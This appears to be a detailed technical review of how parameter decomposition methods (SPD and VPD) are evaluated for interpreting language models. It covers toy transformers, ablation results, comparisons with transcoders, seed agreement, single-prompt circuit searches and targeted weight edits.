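| Layer 1 value | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Layer 2 query | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0 | 1 |
| Layer 2 key | 0 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Layer 2 value | 0 | 5.053 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

An attention head compares a query at one token with keys at others, then copies values from the tokens that match. In the first layer, the query is active at f, and the key and value are active at the first marker. In the second layer, the query is active at the final marker, and the key and value are active at f. The main flaw is that the first-layer key is sometimes active at tokens that aren't part of the circuit.

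Christensen and Smith also investigated how f attends to the marker before it. The first-layer key matrix lines up each token with the position code of the next one. When they left the position code out of f's query, f's attention to the marker fell from 1.0 to 0.0941, so this attention depends on position.

They attribute the 11 subcomponents in the last row to the amount of information the matrix must carry. The vocabulary has 128 tokens, and the final position must receive enough information to identify which one came after the marker. A single rank-one subcomponent would pass on only one number.

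### Correct output with a different attention pattern

With masks equal to the scores, the KL divergence between the target's and the ablated model's outputs was only about 0.0001. The attention patterns matched less closely. Christensen and Smith measured a KL divergence of 0.002 between the two models' patterns in the second layer, but 0.385 in the first. If the target put all its attention on one token, a divergence of 0.385 would mean that the ablated model put 68% of its attention there.

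The scores suggest a harmless explanation. Training measured the loss only at the last token, so attention in the first layer matters only where f looks back at the marker. At other positions, the query subcomponent has a score near 0 and can be removed. Christensen and Smith point out that a head with no active query or key parts still attends to every token equally. The target model may instead attend unevenly at those positions without affecting its answer.

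Attention may also differ at f, with other parts compensating for it. The decomposition would then give the right answer through a partly different mechanism. Reporting the divergence at f separately would distinguish these cases, which a single figure for the whole layer cannot do.

The mismatch therefore does not prove the decomposition is wrong, but it does show that the output loss cannot prove the internal steps match. Cao and colleagues treat this as a reason to ground the parts in internal activations. In this example, however, requiring the same attention at every position would force the decomposition to preserve behaviour the task does not need.

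Another concern is that if different tokens activate different sets of the second-layer value matrix's 11 subcomponents, the set itself could help identify the answer. There are 462 ways to choose 5 subcomponents from 11, more than enough to give each of 128 tokens its own set. Training on random masks limits this shortcut. The published output figures would not reveal it, because they are for masks equal to the scores, but testing the same decomposition with random and adversarial masks would.

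Christensen and Smith stress how hard it is to establish the true mechanism even in a toy transformer. The task determines which information must move and where, but not how many subcomponents should carry it.

### Planting a known mechanism in a larger model

The SPD paper suggests inserting an identity matrix into a language model, which was mentioned earlier as a way to choose settings. This would also allow scores to be checked in a larger, realistic model, because the location and weights of the inserted mechanism would be known.

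The expected scores are less certain. In a model with activation vectors of 768 entries, the planted matrix would need 768 rank-one parts. If all of them were important at every token, VPD's two penalties on the scores would together add about 1.3 to the loss at its final settings, compared with 0.22 in its actual run. Training would therefore push strongly toward removing directions that matter little on a given token, and by the definition of importance this could be correct. A planted matrix that acts on only a few directions would give a clearer test.

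Bushnaq and colleagues also suggest testing on a mechanism that language models already contain, so the model needs no change. The embedding matrix has one vector for each token in the vocabulary, so a good decomposition should give each token its own subcomponent. This is an easy case because each position uses exactly one vector. Success here would not show that a method can handle layers where many features overlap.

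### What success on toy models leaves open

The toy inputs are unusually convenient because their features appear independently, whereas in text many features occur together. Suppose two features were always present with equal values. One rank-one part could then read their sum and write half the sum of their columns. A second part would read their difference, which is always zero, so removing it would never change the output. The two parts would still add up to the original weights, but the penalty would be 1 instead of 2. The columns of M would therefore no longer be the best decomposition, even though M had not changed.

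Researchers could also use the expected answer to choose the settings. They could see immediately from the table of scores when SPD's sparsity penalty was too weak or too strong. They have no such table for a language model, so finding the right parts of a toy model after this tuning does not show that they could find them without the table.

The tests were also less demanding than the ones VPD uses. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues note that no earlier application of SPD had measured reconstruction under adversarial ablations. A decomposition with the right columns and clean scores might still have failed such a test. The estimators were simpler too. In the SPD paper's toy models, each scoring network received a single number, and the attention-based estimator for the induction model used the inputs to one matrix at a time. Their success is therefore weak evidence that VPD's shared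 transformer predicts importance well.

Finally, these models do not show what happens when a network has several mechanisms for the same task. Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that a decomposition might reproduce the behaviour with only some of them and lose the others. They consider this problem unresolved for both full decompositions and their targeted method. A toy model with two known routes to the same answer would test this directly, provided researchers decided beforehand whether the decomposition should keep one or both.

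## Checking scores on a language model

Researchers have to judge a language model's decomposition indirectly because there is no known answer to compare it against. Bushnaq and colleagues tested VPD's decomposition in several ways, with mixed results. For example, the model still predicts text fairly well with most parts removed, but training runs with different random seeds produce noticeably different parts.

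### The target model and its live parts

Bushnaq and colleagues trained their own four-layer, 67-million-parameter target model on part of the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books, papers and code. Training ran for 100,000 steps, each on 1,024 texts of 512 tokens.

Of VPD's 38,912 subcomponents, 9,972 were live at the end, with an average score above one millionth. On an average token, 205 subcomponents had a score above 0.

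| Layer | Live subcomponents | Nonzero scores per token | Share of live subcomponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 44.6 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 848 | 18.9 | 2.2% |
| 2 | 1,943 | 49.5 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 3,472 | 92.0 | 2.6% |
| Total | 9,972 | 205.0 | 2.1% |

Each attention subcomponent contains 1,536 numbers and each MLP subcomponent contains 3,840, so the 205 subcomponents contain between 0.3 and 0.8 million numbers, or about 1% to 3% of the decomposed weights. A full account of one prediction is longer, because attention also uses the results of subcomponents at earlier tokens.

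### Predicting text with parts removed

A short description is useful only if the parts it leaves out are unnecessary. To check this, Bushnaq and colleagues removed parts and measured the model's cross-entropy on validation texts. Cross-entropy is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so lower is better. The table's third column converts each cross-entropy loss L to e^(−L), a typical probability for the correct token. Every row except the target model's leaves out the delta components.

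| Masks | Cross-entropy | Typical probability of the correct token | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 2.71 | 6.7% | 100% |
| All at 1 | 2.72 | 6.6% | 82.4% |
| Random, between each score and 1 | 2.84 | 5.8% | 26.9% |
| 1 if the score is above 0, otherwise 0 | 2.94 | 5.3% | 11.8% |
| 1 if the score is above 0.1, otherwise 0 | 2.95 | 5.2% | 11.3% |
| Equal to the scores | 2.99 | 5.0% | 9.4% |
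| 1 if the score is above 0.5, otherwise 0 | 3.02 | 4.9% | 8.0% |

With all the masks at 1, the scores have no effect, so this row shows only that the subcomponents nearly add up to the original weights without the delta components.

Random masks use the scores, but a subcomponent with a score of 0 keeps half its strength on average, so much of the supposedly unneeded computation still runs. With these masks, the loss rises by 0.13.

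Rounding every score above 0 up to 1 is closer to how a reader would use the decomposition. This keeps the about 205 subcomponents that the estimator marks as important and deletes the rest, which raises the loss by 0.23. Raising the threshold to 0.1 adds only another 0.01, so subcomponents with scores between 0 and 0.1 contribute little to average performance.

Using the scores themselves as masks gives a higher loss than either of these thresholds. It keeps the same subcomponents as the threshold of 0, but reduces those with fractional scores to the lowest strength their scores allow.

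A threshold of 0.5 removes more than the scores justify. A subcomponent with a score of 0.4 should keep at least 40% of its strength, but this test deletes it. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the loss by 0.07, which shows that subcomponents with scores in that range are somewhat useful. It is not evidence that the scores are wrong. The 0.1 threshold also deletes subcomponents that should keep some of their strength, but with less effect.

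The target and ablated models can have the same cross-entropy even when their predictions differ. Suppose the target gives two words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the ablated model reverses them. If each word comes next half the time, the two models have the same cross-entropy, but the KL divergence between them is 0.08. In VPD's final evaluation, the KL divergence under random masks was 0.24, while cross-entropy rose by only 0.13, even though that evaluation masked only some of the matrices at each token.

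Bushnaq and colleagues also compared text that the model generated under different masks and judged it similar to the target model's text in most cases. They treat good reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful decomposition.

### Why a small rise in loss can matter

A rise in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 is large compared with the model's improvement over most of its training, even though the two values are close. The ablated model's loss is therefore also reported as "pretraining compute recovered", the share of the target model's total training compute that had been used when the target model reached that same loss.

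Every step of the target's training used the same amount of data, so the percentages can be converted to steps. The target reached a loss of 3.02 after about 8,000 of its 100,000 steps, and 2.84 after about 26,900. The last 92,000 steps lowered the loss by only 0.31. Deleting everything with a score of 0 leaves a model that predicts text about as well as the target did after 11,800 steps.

Late progress is slow partly because much of what remains to be learned helps on very few tokens. If a model learns a fact that raises the probability of the correct word from 1% to 50%, and the fact matters on one token in 10,000, the average loss falls by ln 50 / 10,000, or about 0.0004. A gap of 0.23 equals the effect of nearly 600 such facts. If the missing performance consisted of rare skills, a decomposition could reproduce ordinary text well while leaving out what a researcher wanted to study.

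The percentages probably overstate how well the ablated models perform. The target's learning rate was still high in the middle of its training, which usually keeps the loss above what a shorter but complete run would reach. A complete run with 26.9% of the compute would probably have reached a loss below 2.84.

The measure is also very sensitive near the end of training, where the loss curve is almost flat. A difference of about 0.01 in loss lowers the figure from 100% to 82.4%. Two models with the same loss may also have learned different things, so the ablated model need not resemble the target at step 11,800.

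Bushnaq and colleagues know of only one other method with a published figure for this measure, the sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a small number of active features. Replacing the activations at one layer of GPT-4 with the output of a 16-million-feature autoencoder recovered 10% of the compute. VPD's 8% to 27% covers every layer, which is harder, but its target model is tiny. The percentages also depend on how flat each model's training curve was at the end, so the comparison is weak evidence that VPD does better.

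### Why training must leave the rounded scores alone

A training loss using rounded scores would be too easy to satisfy, as would one using masks equal to the scores. For example, a decomposition could satisfy the loss on rounded scores by splitting a mechanism into parts that the target model doesn't have.

Suppose one of the model's mechanisms copies a two-dimensional signal unchanged. The correct decomposition has two subcomponents, and most signals require both. Suppose also that the signal in the training texts always lies along one of eight directions spaced evenly over a half circle. Training could replace the two subcomponents with eight, each copying the signal along one direction. The estimator would then give a score of 1 to the subcomponent that matches the current signal and 0 to the other seven.

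This halves the number of important subcomponents and gives the exact output with rounded scores. But the other seven also respond to the signal, because most of their directions are not perpendicular to it:

| Masks | Strength of the copied signal (correct value 1) |
|---|---|
| Rounded scores | 1 |
| Random, between each score and 1 | 2.5 on average |
| All at 1 | 4 |

The eight subcomponents are just the directions that happened to occur in the data. Random masks reveal the mistake because they partly switch on subcomponents that should be off. Bushnaq and colleagues give a general version of this example as their main reason for expecting VPD to avoid such splitting.

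The rounded-score test is informative only if training does not optimize for it. It would also become less informative if researchers trained many decompositions and repeatedly chose the one with the best result, even if no run had used that result as a loss.

### Comparison with transcoders

Transcoders are the main alternative for the MLP blocks. A transcoder learns to reproduce a block's output from its input using many features, only a few of which are active on any given token. A per-layer transcoder replaces one block. The features of a cross-layer transcoder can also add to the outputs of later blocks.

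Bushnaq and colleagues trained both kinds on the same target model, with lists of about 4,000 and 32,000 features and an average of 8 to 64 active at a time. They then replaced all four MLP blocks at once and measured the rise in cross-entropy. The comparison doesn't cover attention, which VPD also decomposes.

It is unclear how many subcomponents one transcoder feature should count for. VPD splits each MLP block into two matrices, whereas one cross-layer feature can write to several blocks. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore counted active parts in three ways:

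- the number active per transcoder layer or weight matrix;
- the number involved in reconstructing each MLP block's output;
- the total number of parameters in the active parts.

When each method used its standard training loss, VPD raised cross-entropy less for a given amount of activity under all three counts. None of these counts includes the 539 million weights in VPD's estimator.

The training losses favoured VPD in this test. VPD learns to preserve the model's final output, which is closely related to what the test measures, while transcoders normally learn to reproduce each block's own output. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that this is arguably unfair. VPD also trained on about 13 billion tokens, compared with 500 million for the transcoders. It is unclear how much the transcoders would have improved with more training.

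To match the objectives, Bushnaq and colleagues trained new transcoders on the KL divergence of the final output. They used three protocols, which differ in what each transcoder receives when others are also in place:

- Clean input: every transcoder receives the activations from the target model's normal run.
- Error-propagating: each transcoder receives activations that already contain the errors of earlier ones.
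- Single layer: only one MLP block is replaced at a time.

They then tested every model under all three. The table gives their main results for per-layer transcoders, with VPD's scores above 0 rounded up to 1.

| Method and training protocol | Test protocol | Rise in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders, clean input | Clean input | 0.18 at best |
| Transcoders, clean input | Error-propagating | about 2.9 to 3.5 |
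| Transcoders, error-propagating | Error-propagating | 0.32 at best |
| Transcoders, error-propagating | Clean input | about 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Transcoders, single layer | Single layer | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| Transcoders, single layer | All four blocks at once | 0.56 to 0.99 |
| VPD | Any of the three | 0.32 to 0.42 |

VPD no longer has the overall lead. The best transcoders do better when the test matches their training, and with a single block replaced, their rise is about half of VPD's or less. But they do far worse when the protocol changes, while VPD performs about the same. Cross-layer transcoders show the same pattern.

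Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors. A transcoder trained with error-propagating input has to reproduce its own MLP block and also correct the errors of earlier transcoders. When those errors are absent, its corrections introduce new ones. VPD has less opportunity to compensate this way because its masked model keeps the target's architecture and uses parts of the target's weights. Bushnaq and colleagues regard VPD's somewhat higher loss in the matched tests as an expected consequence of faithfulness.

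Compensation explains the transcoders' results well, but VPD's stability may also have a simpler cause. VPD's training masks a different random selection of matrices at each token, so it covers conditions similar to all three tests, while each transcoder's training covers only one. Training transcoders on a random mixture of the protocols would show how much of VPD's advantage comes from this variety.

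VPD's figure is also hard to reconcile with the earlier ablation table. In that table, rounding every score above 0 up to 1 in all 24 matrices raised the loss by 0.23. Here the loss rises by at least 0.32, even though only the MLP blocks are replaced. The tests may have used different texts or treated the delta components differently.

### What happens with more capacity

Because of feature splitting, the number of features in a transcoder depends as much on the chosen dictionary size as on the model. In the extreme case, a transcoder could memorise a separate feature for every training example.

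To see whether VPD does the same, Bushnaq and colleagues trained it with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents, a range of 19,456 to 155,648. All four runs ended with between 6,500 and 7,000 live subcomponents, and with similar sparsity and reconstruction. In the transcoders, by contrast, nearly every available feature was live at both list lengths, so the number of live features grew almost in proportion to list length.

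This test counts a subcomponent as live if it is active at least once per million tokens. Its totals are not comparable with the 9,972 from the main analysis, which counts subcomponents whose average score is above one millionth. Even so, it is surprising that this test's totals are lower. No score can exceed 1, so a subcomponent with an average above one millionth must have a nonzero score on more than one token in a million. On the same texts, this test should therefore count at least as many subcomponents as the main analysis. It can count fewer only if it ignores small scores, leaves out some matrices or uses different texts, and Bushnaq and colleagues do not say which applies.

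They also checked for splitting by comparing output directions. If a part in a small decomposition has several close matches in a larger one, the larger one may have split it. They counted two parts as a match when the cosine similarity of their output vectors was above 0.5. For per-layer transcoders, 57.0% of the live features in the 4,000-feature version had more than one match in the 32,000-feature version. For VPD, only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest run had more than one match in the largest.

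The 2.7% is weaker evidence than it seems, because VPD's subcomponents generally have low similarity between runs, and a subcomponent with no match also counts as unsplit. The share with exactly one match would distinguish stable subcomponents from those that disappeared or changed.

The constant number of live subcomponents is better evidence. It shows that, at least on this model, VPD doesn't use more subcomponents just because more are available. Bushnaq and colleagues report the same pattern in every model they have decomposed with SPD or VPD, including a smaller language model trained on simple stories. The number could still be wrong, because all four runs used a similar balance between reconstruction and sparsity, and a different balance might have produced a different count.

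### Whether each part has a consistent topic

A part is easier to understand if the texts that activate it have something in common. Bushnaq and colleagues measured this with intruder detection, the same kind of odd-one-out test that Cao and colleagues used. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time. The intruders came from texts with a similar density of activity, so the judge could not just pick the text with the fewest active tokens.

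VPD's results improved greatly when the test counted a subcomponent as active only at scores above 0.1. With that threshold, its subcomponents did about as well as transcoders trained layer by layer and better than transcoders trained on the final output.

Bushnaq and colleagues justify the threshold with the ablation table, where deleting everything with a score of 0.1 or less raises the loss only from 2.94 to 2.95. This is a good argument for ignoring low scores on average, but a few of them could still matter on rare inputs, since a rare effect hardly changes the average loss. The threshold also limits the result to the clearer uses of each subcomponent, rather than every use that the estimator marks as important.

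The attention matrices in layer 1 contain some plausible examples:

- a query subcomponent that is active on forms of "to be" and similar verbs;
- a key subcomponent for the word "it";
- a value subcomponent for conjunctions such as "and" and "but";
- an output subcomponent for the titles and introductions of texts, especially scientific papers.

Bushnaq and colleagues also had a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, write labels for the 10,000 most frequently active subcomponents. For each subcomponent, Gemini received up to 30 examples with scores above 0.1, each with 20 tokens of context on either side. The labels are not always right. Two query subcomponents mostly respond to the position just after a text's first token, but their labels don't reflect this. According to *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a later post from Goodfire, a value subcomponent labelled as German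 was not purely German.

Intruder detection measures how consistent a subcomponent's inputs are, but not what the subcomponent does with them. A subcomponent could respond only to German text and still have several unrelated effects on the model's predictions. A useful mechanism could also score poorly because it responds to a pattern that a judge reading short texts cannot recognise.

Cao and colleagues' intruder scores for VPD were close to guessing on two larger models. Those scores come from decompositions of single matrices, so it is unclear whether model size or the different setup caused the poor results.

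### Agreement between random seeds

If a model had one correct decomposition and VPD could find it, runs with different random seeds should produce the same parts. Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD with five seeds and compared the runs by mean max cosine similarity, the measure of direction from the toy-model tests. This time they matched each part with its closest counterpart in another run.

| Method | Part compared | Average best similarity |
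|---|---|---|
| VPD | Write vectors U | 0.48 |
| VPD | Read vectors V | 0.52 |
| VPD | Whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
| VPD | Grouped components | 0.32 |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained layer by layer | Features | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained layer by layer | Features | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on the final output | Features | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on the final output | Features | 0.35 |
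| VPD before training | Write or read vectors | 0.13 |
| VPD before training | Whole subcomponents | 0.01 |

VPD's vectors agree much better than they did before training, but a similarity of 0.5 still means an angle of 60 degrees. Transcoders trained layer by layer are far more consistent than VPD, while transcoders trained on the final output, as VPD is, are slightly less consistent. This suggests that much of the inconsistency comes from training on the final output, which leaves the steps inside the model less constrained.

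The 0.28 for whole subcomponents isn't directly comparable to the transcoders' 0.81, because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the similarity of their write vectors multiplied by the similarity of their read vectors. If both pairs of vectors have a similarity of 0.5, the matrices have a similarity of 0.25. To reach 0.81 for whole subcomponents, both pairs would need a similarity of 0.9.

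Some disagreement is harmless because, as with the identity matrix, many equally good pairs of subcomponents can make up the same mechanism, and different seeds will produce different pairs. Grouping each pair into one component should remove that difference. But the grouped components score only 0.32, so either these equivalent pairs account for little of the disagreement or the grouping is poor. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune the grouping carefully, and it is limited to subcomponents that are important at the same token.

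It is unclear how much weight to give to agreement between runs with different seeds. Neural networks can often do the same computation in many ways, so there may well be a range of equally faithful decompositions. That would limit what a single run can establish. Until two runs agree on a subcomponent, a researcher has little reason to call it the model's own mechanism rather than one of several possible descriptions.

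Averages may also hide differences between subcomponents, since frequently used ones could be nearly identical across seeds while rarely used ones vary widely. Reporting agreement by frequency of use would show which parts of a decomposition are stable.

### Mechanisms used on nearly every token

The average live subcomponent is important on only about 2% of tokens, but the earlier objection was that VPD may fail on mechanisms in constant use. The developer who answered it, under Bushnaq and colleagues' announcement, pointed to the query–key pair in layer 1 that makes the model attend to recent tokens. The query subcomponent is important on 96.7% of tokens and the key subcomponent on 99.8%, and they have the largest weights in their matrices. Their interaction is strongest at short distances and appears in several attention heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed this query subcomponent,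 attention to recent tokens fell sharply, but removing others from the same matrix hardly changed average attention.

The example shows that the penalties don't prevent VPD from finding a mechanism that the model uses constantly. At VPD's final settings, a subcomponent that is important on every token adds about 0.0017 to the loss per use, compared with 0.0012 for one that is important on 1,000 tokens per batch. This difference is small if the subcomponent contributes a lot to the model's computation.

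Separating several such mechanisms is harder. Suppose two circuits in one matrix have different read and write vectors, and the model uses them independently. VPD could learn one subcomponent for each circuit, or two subcomponents that each mix both circuits. Both pairs sum to the same weights, but the model needs both mixed subcomponents whenever it uses either circuit.

| Share of tokens that use each circuit | Important subcomponents per token, separate | Important subcomponents per token, mixed | Saving from separating them |
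|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.38 | 47% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.50 | 33% |
| 90% | 1.80 | 1.98 | 9% |
| 99% | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1% |

Separating the circuits always lowers the minimality penalty here, which supports the developer's claim that VPD should in theory distinguish even frequent circuits. But at 99% the reduction is so small that noise in training could easily outweigh it. The developer did not know whether VPD could separate very frequent circuits in practice. The query–key pair doesn't settle this, because it is one dominant mechanism rather than several competing for the same matrix.

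### Replications and larger models

When Bushnaq and colleagues announced VPD, they wrote that parameter decomposition was more or less ready for use at scale. But as of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a full VPD decomposition of a larger language model or an independent replication of this one.

Several related results fall short of that. Christensen and Smith found subcomponents for concepts such as "golf" and "basketball" in GPT-2 small, but they used SPD and only two sentences. Cao and colleagues ran VPD on larger models, but on one matrix at a time. The experiments in *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* use the original 67-million-parameter model and its existing decomposition, so they test whether the subcomponents are useful for editing, not whether a new run would find them again.

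In *SVD and VPD*, a post on a personal site, bigsnarfdude describes an outside attempt that stopped after 11,800 of 50,000 planned steps because of the cost of compute. By then the adversarial loss had fallen below 2.0 and the number of active subcomponents differed between layers, which the blogger took as signs that the method could work. The blogger estimates that a decomposition of publishable quality would need 200,000 steps and a larger estimator. The unfinished run can't confirm or refute the published results, but it shows that cost is an obstacle to checking them.

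Work on much larger models has taken a different approach. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay published by Goodfire in October 2026, Cammarata argues that researchers can understand most neurons directly in models with up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata attributes the confusing neurons in an influential early image model largely to design problems and weak tools, rather than to superposition. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that model's last layer became easy to interpret.

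The essay presents this as a working hypothesis and does not test VPD. If the hypothesis holds for language models, it weakens one of the main reasons for learning new parts instead of using the neurons a model already has. VPD's published comparison includes transcoders but no neuron baseline. One could keep only the most important neurons at each token, delete the rest, and compare the rise in cross-entropy with VPD's at the same number of active parameters.

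## Testing scores on single behaviours and by editing weights

Average results over general text do not show whether the scores are right for a particular behaviour, such as choosing a pronoun. Researchers have checked the scores for single behaviours by finding the subcomponents that a single prediction needs, and by editing a few subcomponents to see whether the model changes as expected.

### Why one prediction needs fewer parts

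VPD's estimator learns to preserve the model's whole output at every token. On "The princess lost her crown", it has to mark as important the subcomponents that help predict "crown" after "her", even if a researcher only wants to know why the model predicts "her" after "lost".

The same problem arises at a single position. Suppose the model gives "her" a probability of 0.6, "the" 0.3 and "a" 0.1, and removing a subcomponent swaps the last two. The KL divergence is then 0.22, so the subcomponent counts as important. But the probability of "her" is still 0.6, so an explanation of why the model predicts "her" can leave the subcomponent out.

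VPD averages 205 subcomponents per token, so the three tokens up to "lost" would have about 600 in total. To get a shorter list, Bushnaq and colleagues optimise a new set of scores for one prompt and one prediction.

### Optimising scores for one prompt

The procedure works as follows:

1. Run the trained estimator on the prompt. At each token, list the subcomponents with scores above 0. All other scores stay at 0 from then on.
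2. Give each entry on the list its own adjustable number, starting from the estimator's raw output. The hard sigmoid turns this number into a score, as in normal training.
3. Choose masks within the ranges that the scores permit, run the model and compute the loss.
4. Adjust the numbers to reduce the loss, and repeat. The pronoun prompts took 2,000 rounds.
5. Keep the entries whose scores are still above 0.

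Only the adjustable numbers change. The target model's weights and the read and write vectors stay fixed, and the estimator does nothing after supplying the starting values. For the princess prompt, the loss was

L = 0.5 L_random + 0.5 L_adv + 0.09 L_min,

where L_min is the minimality penalty with p = 0.3. Each of the other two terms is −ln p(her) at the token "lost", one under random masks and the other under adversarial masks. The adversary, which controls only the entries on the list, searches for four steps in each round.

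This procedure can remove subcomponents from the estimator's list but cannot add any. It can therefore find unnecessary subcomponents in the list, but not ones that are missing because the estimator wrongly scored them 0.

Unlike a true reconstruction loss, the single-word loss, −ln p, favours scores that make the prediction more confident than the original. The target model gives "her" a probability of 0.586, but the loss is lowest at a probability of 1. Bushnaq and colleagues also describe a version that uses the KL divergence at the chosen position, which would penalise the added confidence, but their case studies use the single-word loss.

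Researchers need a full decomposition before they can prune it like this. Vigouroux and Sharkey's targeted method does not need one, and it can cover anything from one prompt to a large subtask. They used it on a language model with four transformer blocks to extract a submodel that handles only CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages.

### How the model chooses "her"

Bushnaq and colleagues ran the search on the princess prompt with three kinds of mask. The table gives the number of subcomponents each search kept, counting each token separately, and the probability of "her" under different test masks.

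| Masks during the search | Subcomponents kept | Test: equal to the scores | Test: random | Test: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random and adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| Random only | 14 | not reported | not reported | below 0.0005 |
| Equal to the scores | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

The adversary can leave every listed subcomponent intact, which would give a probability close to the target model's 0.586. The worst case therefore cannot be much higher than that, so 0.443 is fairly close to the best possible result. Bushnaq and colleagues take the remaining gap as a sign that even the 150 subcomponents miss some of the relevant computation. The test search also had only four steps, and a longer one might have found a lower probability.

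To see how the subcomponents work together, they estimated the direct influence of each one on later ones. The estimate multiplies three numbers: the earlier subcomponent's inner activation, its score, and the gradient of the later subcomponent's inner activation with respect to it. They block the gradient through all other subcomponents, which excludes indirect effects. Two pathways had the strongest influence on "her":

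- Starting from "princess", two subcomponents in the layer 0 MLP lead to a value subcomponent and an output subcomponent in layer 3's attention. These appear to carry the information that the subject is female from "princess" to "lost".
- Starting from "lost", two subcomponents in the layer 2 MLP respond to the verb and make an object pronoun more likely.

The set of six consists of exactly these two pathways. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed only the attention output subcomponent from the target model, the model's top prediction changed to "his". This confirms that the model relies on that subcomponent for the pronoun's gender, but it tests only one of the 150 subcomponents.

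The matching prompt about a prince gave 160 subcomponents. Of the 150 from the princess prompt, 95 reappeared at the same token, including those in the pathway that starts from the verb, but the subcomponents that carry femaleness did not. A search on the prince prompt without random or adversarial masks again kept six. Using only those six, the model predicted "his" for the princess prompt. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the model may predict a male pronoun unless something in the text contradicts it.

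### Whether a search without an adversary is misleading

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the set of six is unfaithful, because it treats many subcomponents as removable when they are not. It looks like a much better explanation than the set of 150 because it is short, has a clear interpretation, and still predicts "her" on "The lady lost her crown".

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose part A adds 3 to the logit of "her", part B adds 4 to the logit of "his", and part C subtracts 4 from the logit of "his". With only these two words to choose from, the probabilities are:

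| Parts left in place | Probability of "her" |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 95% |
| A only | 95% |
| A and B | 27% |
| A and C | 99.9% |

A search that removes all the unimportant parts together would keep only A. But an adversary would remove C and leave B, so C also needs a high score. C does not directly contribute to "her", but it suppresses a competing answer. Bushnaq and colleagues give the same explanation for the set of six, which is enough to produce "her" but does not suppress the pathways to other words.

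Their second case study gives the best evidence for the claim. The prompt is "u, v" in angle brackets, and after "v" the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. The search with an adversary kept 158 subcomponents, while the search using masks equal to the scores kept 14. Five of the 158 are in the output matrix of layer 1's attention at "v". Removing these five had very different effects in three tests:

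| Test | Probability of the closing bracket after removal |
|---|---|
| Target model, otherwise intact | 0.015 |
| The set of 158, with adversarial masks | 0.021 |
| The set of 158, with masks equal to the scores | about 1.000 |

The real model needs the five subcomponents, as the adversarial test correctly showed. Someone relying on masks equal to the scores would have concluded that they were unnecessary.

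Bushnaq and colleagues also make a weaker argument, which treats high task performance as a further sign of unfaithfulness because sets found without an adversary often do better than the target model, reaching nearly 100%. But with masks equal to the scores, the set of 150 also gives "her" a probability of 1.000, higher than the 0.895 from the set of six. The single-word loss encourages overconfidence in both searches, so overconfidence does not distinguish a faithful set from an unfaithful one.

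They also believe the problem probably affects a large share of published work on subnetworks, because most of it uses masks without an adversary. That is plausible, but their evidence comes from a few prompts on one small model. Many of the other studies remove whole attention heads or neurons, often replacing their activations with averages, and nobody has run an equivalent adversarial test on those subnetworks.

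The larger sets may include unnecessary subcomponents, because some of the 150 may only cancel noise that the adversary exploits on this one prompt. Removing them from the intact model in small groups, as in the bracket study, would show which ones the prediction depends on.

### Two facts in GPT-2 small

Christensen and Smith tested single behaviours by editing the original weights. They decomposed GPT-2 small on two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", and found 96 active subcomponents in total. They describe this as a 99% reduction in size, although the count excludes the contribution of attention heads that attend to every token equally.

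Three subcomponents in the first MLP layer were each active on only one part of a name: "obe" (the end of "Kobe"), "Bryant" or "Woods". Christensen and Smith removed the matching directions from the original weight matrices. Removing one direction for "Woods" made "golf" much less likely. The likelihood of "basketball" fell most when they removed the directions for both "obe" and "Bryant". They suggest that "Kobe" is strongly linked to basketball by itself, whereas "Tiger" is not usually a name.

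The edits had little effect on the other athlete's sentence. The model also still output "Tiger Woods" when prompted for the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit seems to have affected only the step from the athlete to the sport.

Christensen and Smith tried the edits on 100 short facts written by GPT-5, such as "The Great Wall of China is in China", to check that the edits were not specific to the two training sentences, and report that unrelated examples were largely unaffected. This is evidence that the edits do not damage the model in general, but most of those facts are unrelated to Bryant, Woods or their sports. A harder test would use other basketball players and golfers, differently worded questions about the same sport, and other facts about the two men. If the edit also left the model unable to state where Woods was born, the direction would represent his identity rather than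 specifically his sport.

The two-sentence dataset also limits what we can conclude from the scores. A subcomponent that is active only on "Woods" in these two sentences might respond to many surnames, or to forests. Training included no other texts on which it could have been penalised for doing so.

Editing the original weights partly protects against invented shortcuts, because removing a direction that the original matrix barely contains would have little effect. The large drop therefore suggests that GPT-2 small uses these directions, though their exact role is uncertain.

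### Rewriting an emoticon subcomponent

Bushnaq and colleagues edited the model's weights to change a behaviour instead of removing it. They wanted the model to complete every emoticon as a surprised face, for example by following a colon with "o". A rule to always predict "o" after a colon would not work, because most colons are not part of emoticons.

Six subcomponents in the layer 2 MLP output matrix responded to the first character of an emoticon and hardly at all elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues chose one of them, kept its read vector V, and replaced its write vector with

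U′ = −α û_o,

where û_o is the direction that most directly raises the logit of "o", scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is there because this subcomponent's inner activation is negative on emoticons. If the inner activation is −2 and α is 3, the subcomponent adds 6 units of û_o.

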